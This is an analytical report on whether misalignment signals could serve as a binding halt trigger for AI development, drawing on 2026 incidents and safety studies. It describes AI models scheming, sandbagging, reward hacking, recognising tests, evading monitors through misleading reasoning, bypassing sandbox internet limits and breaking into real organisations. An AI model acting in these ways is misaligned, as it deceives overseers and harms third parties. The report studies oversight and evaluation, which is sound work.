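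| Laboratory test of diesel cars, until 2015 | Permission to sell the car | Ban on defeat devices, regulators' own tests | A routine that software could recognise | No |
| Argentine price index, 2007–15 | Bond payments, political standing | Trained staff, confidential list of shops | The government could replace the staff | No |
| US price index | Pensions, tax thresholds, bond payments | Career staff, published methods, confidential sample | The president can dismiss the head | Yes, as far as outside prices can show |

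For the three indicators that earned a plain or qualified yes, the measured party didn't choose the measurers and couldn't easily reward them. The Gujarat trial came close to a yes after the researchers added the same feature. But independence alone isn't enough. The regulators who tested diesel cars didn't depend on Volkswagen for their jobs, but they lacked a check that worked differently from the official test.

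Some of the failures were also easier to detect than others. Ambulance times and Gujarat's dust readings had a visible spike beside a threshold, so statistical checks of the official data would have caught them. Those checks would have missed the failures involving Volkswagen's cars and Argentina's price index, where the official figures looked normal and only a separate measurement revealed the problem.

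### Whether the sound indicators simply mattered less

A sceptic could explain much of the table by low stakes rather than by these protections. NAEP is sound because no school loses anything by a bad score, and the Chicago census that Campbell praised was sound because politicians ignored it. On this view, the protections make no difference, and any indicator will become unreliable once enough depends on it.

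Two of the cases show the effect of protections, because the protections changed while the stakes stayed the same. In Gujarat, both groups of plants faced the same regulator and the same heavy penalties. About a tenth of the plants had lost their power or water at least once in the year before the trial. The gap between reported and true compliance still fell by about 80 per cent in the group where the researchers changed the conditions the auditors worked under. In China, a city's leaders had as much to gain from clean readings after monitoring was automated as before, yet reported dust rose by 35 per cent.

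Price indices are a different test because they move very large sums. The United States pays roughly $1.6 trillion a year in Social Security pensions and related benefits, which rise each January with a version of the consumer price index. If the index understated inflation by one percentage point, the government would save about $16 billion in the first year and keep saving in later years, because each increase builds on the last. About $2 trillion of government bonds and the income tax thresholds also follow price indices. Yet Cavallo and his colleague Roberto Rigobon found that online prices and the official US index stayed close for years. This is roughly what Campbell suspected about the cost-of-living index in 1976, and it shows that heavy stakes do not always corrupt an indicator.

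The US consumer price index has heavy consequences, but few of them fall on the people who produce it. The collector who writes down the price of milk earns the same whatever the price is, and the shop has no reason to lie about a price on its shelf. In a school or a police station, the people who gain from the number also help to produce it. Argentina had a similar index, with money already tied to it before 2007, and it went wrong soon after a government with an interest in the result took charge of the staff.

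The people affected by a price index also have opposed interests. Pensioners and bondholders lose if it is too low, and taxpayers lose if it is too high, so somebody has a reason to investigate an error in either direction. Rising school scores please teachers, administrators, politicians and most parents, so few people have a reason to doubt them. In Argentina, opposed interests helped to expose a false price index, but bondholders and rival politicians had no power to correct it.

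Heavy stakes can also harm an index that nobody falsifies, by making it hard to repair. Britain's older measure, the Retail Prices Index, uses a formula that statisticians consider faulty and that tends to overstate inflation. In 2013 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its National Statistics label. The index remained in use, though its own producers didn't recommend it, because many government bonds and rail fares were tied to it and a correction would have taken money from bondholders. The authorities have scheduled the main reform for 2030.

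These findings rest on only eleven cases, which were not chosen at random. Researchers study an indicator when a scandal has broken or when good data happen to exist, so the sample leaves out ordinary indicators that work tolerably well. A "yes" in the table also depends on the checks available. If someone had gamed homicide counts in a way no outsider could detect, the table would still list them as sound. The list of protections is open to hindsight bias, because anyone who already knows which indicators failed can find something that each of them lacked.

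The cases also differ in more than their protections. Argentina and the United States have different courts, currencies and histories of inflation, so comparing their price indices can't isolate the effect of an independent office. Comparing Argentina's index before and after its statistics office lost independence gives better evidence, although inflation was rising at the time, which increased the temptation to manipulate the index. Only the Gujarat trial assigned protections at random, and it covered 473 smaller factories in two regions of one Indian state, too few to test each change separately. A larger trial could give some auditors the surprise re-measurements without the accuracy bonus and others only a central salary, which would show whether a regulator with a limited budget can leave out any of these protections.

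## What a halt trigger based on signs of misalignment would measure

Scientists, campaigners and AI companies have proposed conditions for halting work on AI. Most concern what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it, and few concern misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. No agreement or company policy now in force appears to require a developer to stop training more capable models because it has found signs of misalignment.

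### The proposals so far

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, came close to proposing such a rule at the first meeting in October 2023. The participants recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them and all its copies. In Beijing in March 2024, they named five things an AI system should not do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four. The line about power concerns how a system acts, but most of the others concern what it is able to do, so an obedient model could cross the cyberattack line just by being good enough at hacking.

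The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left the choice of lines to governments. As the deadline approached, the United States had a voluntary accord with its leading AI companies and a hotline with China for reporting incidents, neither of which required a halt.

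The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would limit the computing power used in training, so it would stop large training runs whether or not anyone had seen a model misbehave. Otto Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024) is closer to a halt trigger, because countries including the United States and China would stop risky training once their AI safety institutes judged that humans were close to losing control. The institutes would have to decide what evidence showed this.

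Companies' safety frameworks also rely mainly on assessing capabilities. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under its own framework, Google DeepMind assesses whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control in secret, and responds mainly with more monitoring.

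Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore came to depend partly on Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which does not measure whether its own model is safe.

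Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to report to the state when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law comes closer than the company frameworks to defining a sign of misalignment, but developers can continue training after reporting an incident.

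### Proof of safety or evidence of danger

The proposals from late 2026 would make developers prove that a model is safe before they go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested checkpoints, where developers would need evidence that a model with a certain capability had specific safety properties before it could advance. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that in November he proposed a law that would let regulators block the training of models above a capability threshold if the safeguards didn't match the models' capabilities.

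On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. Eight days later, the company made a similar proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

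Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity reflects how much the model has learned about text but doesn't measure its aims. It could help decide when a developer has to prove that its safeguards work, but it can't show whether they do. It would also miss some progress, because training on particular tasks can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

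Under the checkpoint proposals, developers halt if they can't show that a model is safe, so they have a reason to produce reassuring evidence. Under a misalignment trigger, they halt if somebody finds evidence that the model isn't safe, which gives them a reason not to look. A police force can similarly keep its crime figures low by not recording what victims report.

Developers may find it easy to produce reassuring documents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

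### Tests, readings and incidents

Signs of misalignment can come from tests of a model's behaviour, readings of its internal workings or written reasoning, and real-world incidents.

Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, ran an early set of behavioural tests for *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). The researchers gave each model a goal, then let it come across documents showing, for example, that its developers planned to replace it. Some models tried to switch off their monitoring or to copy what they took to be their weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server. After scheming, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions.

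Researchers can repeat such tests and compare how often different models misbehave. But the situations are invented, and in many of Apollo's tests the model was told to pursue its goal at all costs. A model that disables its monitoring after such an instruction may be following orders too literally. Someone would have to decide whether that counts as misalignment before using the result to trigger a halt.

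Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check this reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model had written out plans to cheat on programming tasks by making the automatic checks pass without solving the problem. A second model that could read the reasoning caught about 95 per cent of the cheating, against about 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. This method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

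Researchers can also look at the activity inside a model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied models that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. A simple statistical classifier applied to the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers knew what to look for because the fault had been planted. Nobody has that advantage with a fault that arises by accident, and NDTV Profit's account of Amodei's essay describes current methods for looking inside models as limited.

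Using real incidents as the indicator avoids the need to invent a scenario, but incidents come late and can be hard to classify. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Meta's Muse model attacked another company, and Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in an outside firm's test. If a model is told to attack a practice target and reaches a real company because someone set up the test badly, it may have done what it was asked. The fault could lie with the model, the test or both.

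It can also be unclear whose model was responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce found tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In each case the company itself made the decision.

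| Case | How the sign came to light | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face detected a break-in | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July–August | Staff reviewed 141,000 past test runs | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training exercises for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A monitoring alert during training | One model for good, and work on its other most capable models for up to 11 days |
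| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests, and its researchers' concerns | A public release planned for October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident or specific warning | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks |

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed an intrusion into its systems. About a week later, OpenAI attributed it to its own AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's slowdown in August: this incident, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI was therefore responding both to what its agents had done and to what a model might be able to do. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

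On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its review had found that Claude broke into three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. If there was one such run for each organisation, a random check of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. A company that reviewed a small sample could honestly have reported no break-ins. Google disclosed its May break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had made inquiries.

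The September case was the closest to a halt trigger. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to have no live internet access, got around the restriction and questioned a public chatbot. It did no obvious damage, but OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. The company treats circumventing restrictions as misalignment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

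The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then abandoned that model's training, even though training had already been correctly penalising the behaviour. It later extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

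The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The incident itself happened 11 days before 1 October, so the wider pause must have been shorter. In the meantime, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The company had strengthened its containment and monitoring, but this did not show that its models had become less inclined to escape.

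OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

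The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping something. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns. The decision stopped a release but didn't commit OpenAI to stop training more capable models, and the public doesn't know what score, if any, would have allowed the release.

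No such sign prompted Anthropic's November delay. The company decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had, and moved pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei wrote that it was acting in advance, without an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. The delay is a useful precedent for caution, but it can't show whether Anthropic would stop if it found unwelcome evidence.

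### What a halt would cost

OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a company with a three-month lead, an 11-day halt would use up about an eighth of it and a six-week halt nearly half. A halt that lasted until somebody demonstrated that the problem was solved might have no end date.

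The loss from a halt depends on which work has to stop. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. It could also end the delay whenever it was satisfied, which a binding trigger would not allow.

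Investors would bear part of the cost of a halt. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Many employees of AI companies own shares too, so the people who run the tests and read the alerts could lose money if their findings set off a halt. More would be at stake than for a hospital manager who risked losing a job over a missed waiting target, because a misalignment finding could threaten the value of the whole company.

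Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to recognise that situation and then act on it. Such a promise leaves the company to judge the evidence after it knows what it would lose by halting.

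If all the leading developers stopped together, none would lose ground to the others. Fudan University summarises a report that proposes such a pause, in which laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. According to the report, a company that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. In a joint pause, developers would still lose revenue from delayed products, and one company's finding could stop its rivals, who would then have a strong interest in disputing it.

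A developer might conceal a sign of misalignment if a halt would set it back three months and the concealed sign had a one-in-five chance of being discovered. By the earlier calculation about penalties for faking, the developer does better by reporting the sign only if discovery adds a penalty worth more than 12 months of progress to the halt itself.

Developers did stop in 2026 without any such penalty, so high stakes don't always lead to concealment. OpenAI even published an embarrassing account of the September incident, but it could decide how much to stop and for how long. Under a binding trigger, calling the agent's behaviour misalignment would have halted the company's most important work, and the staff who chose the word would have known that.

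## Telling a model that has been fixed from one trained to pass

In September OpenAI abandoned the model whose agent had got around its internet restrictions. Large models cost so much that developers will more often want to keep one, by training it further until the bad behaviour stops and then testing it again. If the model passes, one of three things has happened:

- The extra training removed the cause, and the model now behaves well even in situations nobody thought of.
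- The extra training removed only the behaviour that the test looks for, and the model still misbehaves in situations that look different.
- The model behaves well when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Everyone wants the cause removed, because a model in use encounters far more situations than any test contains. But the model passes the repeated test in all three cases, so we can't tell from a pass which one applies.

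In an invented example, developers retrain 100 models after bad findings. In 50 the cause is gone, in 30 only the tested behaviour is gone, and 20 have learned to recognise tests. All 100 pass the original test, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being fixed. The developers then use a *held-out test*, one they have neither seen nor trained against. It catches 24 of the 30 narrow fixes but only 2 of the 20 models that recognise tests, because those models can usually recognise the new test too. Of the 74 models that pass, 50 are fixed, or 68 per cent. The models that recognise tests now make up 24 per cent of those that pass, up from 20 per cent.

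A held-out test therefore works much like the second test that exposed score inflation in schools. It works less well on a model that can recognise when it is being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory routine.

### Training on something close to the test

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously harmful things in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

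The researchers first tried to prepare the model for the test. They generated dilemmas with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data of that kind brought it to about 1 per cent.

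A misalignment rate of 1 per cent on the test doesn't by itself show that a model has been fixed. The researchers report that training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

They then tried examples that look very little like the test, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios had, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment. So two models can both score about 1 per cent even though one has improved more widely, and interpreting the score requires knowing what the developer trained the model on.

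One of Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows the same pattern. After training on the imitation scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Training can also leave a fault in place that appears only in response to certain requests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, which earlier work had found makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They then trained the model on 10,000 ordinary helpful and honest conversations, and its rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero. When they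 asked for the answers in a format that resembled the original coding tasks, the rate was about ten times higher.

The higher rate was only 0.41 per cent. The researchers put eight questions to each of three trained copies 100 times and got about ten bad answers in 2,400, compared with about one at the lower rate. Their other results are stronger. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of a single mixed set of training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time in the code-like format. Developers are likely to face the mixed case, since a few bad examples can slip into a large and mostly good collection. However, the researchers had planted this fault and knew which format to try.

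### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

The best evidence that a fix can hold beyond the test used in training comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study of whether AI agents can do the repair work themselves. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small, openly available models from other developers. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief.

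For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five public *benchmarks*, or standard tests. The program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed on each benchmark, then combined these shares using a geometric mean. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would get 40 per cent from an ordinary average but zero from a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

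The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to one further benchmark, which the researchers kept for checking. Another model checked each agent's code for forbidden shortcuts. Even so, the researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

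For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations the researchers used as a further check. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the humans had only one attempt each, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

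When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Using several tests from different sources seems to make a narrow fix harder, though not impossible.

A method can also beat the untrained model and still leave much of the failure in place. The benchmark was hidden from the agents, but the researchers had picked it themselves. They didn't test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would usually receive.

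In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 examples. That early version then scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72. Because the training targeted the audit, the 65 per cent score is not an independent check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about work that has no clear benchmark. Developers will know if automated research plainly fails to align a model, but errors that neither humans nor agents notice will leave them wrongly confident in the result. Chen and colleagues accept that their own results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise.

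### Models that recognise the test

Before 2026, developers already had evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI, reported that the company's o3 model came to recognise alignment tests more often during a stretch of training that improved its capabilities, before any safety training. Its written reasoning identified them as tests in 2 per cent of cases at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end, though OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tests during this period. The figure stayed at zero in capability tests, so o3 wasn't simply calling everything a test.

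In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train covert behaviour out of o3 by teaching it, before acting, to recall and reason about rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert acts fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Because these tests differed from the training, this is better evidence of a real change than a good score on the original test would be. But o3 acted covertly less often when it recognised a test than when it didn't, and the researchers couldn't rule out that recognition explained part of the fall.

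The March 2026 post describes a similar puzzle in o3's ordinary training. One test checks whether the model will falsify records that exceed a permitted limit. It did so in 95.2 per cent of cases at the end of capabilities training and 0.7 per cent at release. Over the same period, its written reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest, or to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the difference.

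Results got worse on another test, in which the researchers told the model that a high score would stop its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It did so in 1.7 per cent of cases before the later training and in 10.8 per cent afterwards, while the rate at which it reasoned about grading and oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. A developer who had looked only at the falsified records would have missed both increases.

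Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested a model's motives without relying on its own account of them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set described graders who reward finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Suppose one copy is honest 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The 50-point difference measures how much the model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader wants. A model that was honest for its own reasons would show little difference.

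On two tests of honesty, the difference was small for an early version of o3 and large for a later one. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On a question of coding style, that model's sensitivity to the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model trained to cheat changed much less, but Redwood had also judged its cheating habit weaker.

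The result shows why a good honesty score is ambiguous, but the versions of o3 in this experiment had received no safety training, so we can't conclude that the released model was honest only to please a grader. The method also requires someone to train copies of the model, so an outside tester would need the developer's cooperation for most commercial models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of several models, describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. The study also found that some part of every model's internal processing distinguished tests from real use, so a model that never mentions a test may still have detected one.

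*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that a model can be aware of a test in more than one sense, and that claims based on safety benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which sense was measured.

### When written reasoning becomes a weaker guide

Most of these findings depend on models writing down their reasoning, and so did the monitor that caught OpenAI's model cheating at programming tasks. If models write down less of the reasoning that matters, developers lose one of their best ways to tell a fixed model from one that is aware of being tested.

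OpenAI reported such a loss when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller technical report as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

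The same overview calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI also found that Astra took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. This is better evidence of a real improvement, because an observer can see a deleted file whatever the model wrote about it. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

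The problem could grow as companies change how they build models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen in numbers that people can't read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the company's chief scientist that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

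A model can also write out plenty of reasoning that misleads. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. In the worst one, its Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the record with the reasoning included, the monitor accepted the claim about a simulation and flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, compared with about half when the reasoning was removed.

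In another of the incidents, the monitor caught an internal research model, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases.

Anthropic had made the same mistake as its monitor. In July it said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. By September it thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company shouldn't have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed.

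### The same problem in tests of capability

A model can also pass a test of skill without having the skill. The most common reason is *contamination*, which happens when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the training data. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed because many use real bugs from public software projects, and the correct fixes are online, where companies collect training data.

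In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave OpenAI's GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes were old problems would be 1 in 184,756. The newer problems might have been somewhat harder, but memorization is the likelier explanation for a gap that size.

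Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that 8 to 18 per cent of HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems, overlapped with large public collections of training data. They also showed that a contaminated model can pass the usual checks for overlap. Problems written after the model's training ended are safer, though they lose their value once the next model trains on them.

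Cheating during the test creates a different difficulty, because somebody has to decide how to score it. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
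|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success treats a shortcut as a real solution. Leaving such attempts out avoids both errors but removes the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

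Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. A rule for models with a time horizon above 24 hours would cover GPT-5.6 Sol or exempt it depending on how METR scored the cheating.

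### Outside testers and real use

METR wasn't involved in building GPT-5.6 Sol and could publish an awkward result, which is the main benefit of an outside tester. An outsider has less reason to stop looking for problems once the score is good, and can ask questions the developer didn't prepare for. But a model can still recognise that an outsider is testing it.

Records of what models did outside alignment tests are a more independent check. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the hacking incidents revealed. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

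Anthropic's first review of its records missed some runs that had internet access. One of those runs included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also discovered that its tests had failed to distinguish a better model from a worse one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task was legitimately blocked. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so the company released it. After the incidents, Anthropic built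 a new test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

In a simulation of the hacking incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In all the harmful runs, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Recognising a test had made OpenAI's o3 behave better, but here it went together with worse behaviour. So nobody can correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in the test.

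METR is also investigating these incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. With this kind of access, an outsider can compare test results with what a model did elsewhere instead of relying on another test.

Ordinary use can be checked in the same way, but it takes a lot of reading. OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of conversations with its internal coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

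## Designing a halt trigger and judging it against the robust indicators

Nobody has yet written a binding halt trigger based on signs of misalignment, so designers can still build in the protections that kept other indicators believable. The table shows which of those protections AI companies already have in their tests and records and which a trigger could add.

| Protection | Can a halt trigger have it? | Evidence |
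|---|---|---|
| Measurers who don't depend on the developer | Possible | METR works inside Anthropic and can publish without approval, but the arrangement is voluntary |
| An instrument that is hard to tamper with | Partly | OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that graded them |
| A test that the model can't recognise | Not with present methods | OpenAI's o3 behaved better when it recognised a test, while Mythos 5 recognised the simulation in every harmful run |
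| A second measure without stakes | Possible, but hard to keep | Records of real runs exposed incidents that Anthropic's audits gave no warning of, but a record that can cause a halt has stakes of its own |
| Raw records that outsiders can check | The records exist, but outsiders see few of them | Anthropic scanned about 481 million records itself |
| New questions | Possible | Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed tests close to its training and misbehaved in situations far from it |
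| Graded consequences | Possible | In September 2026 OpenAI stopped one training run, then most work on its best models |
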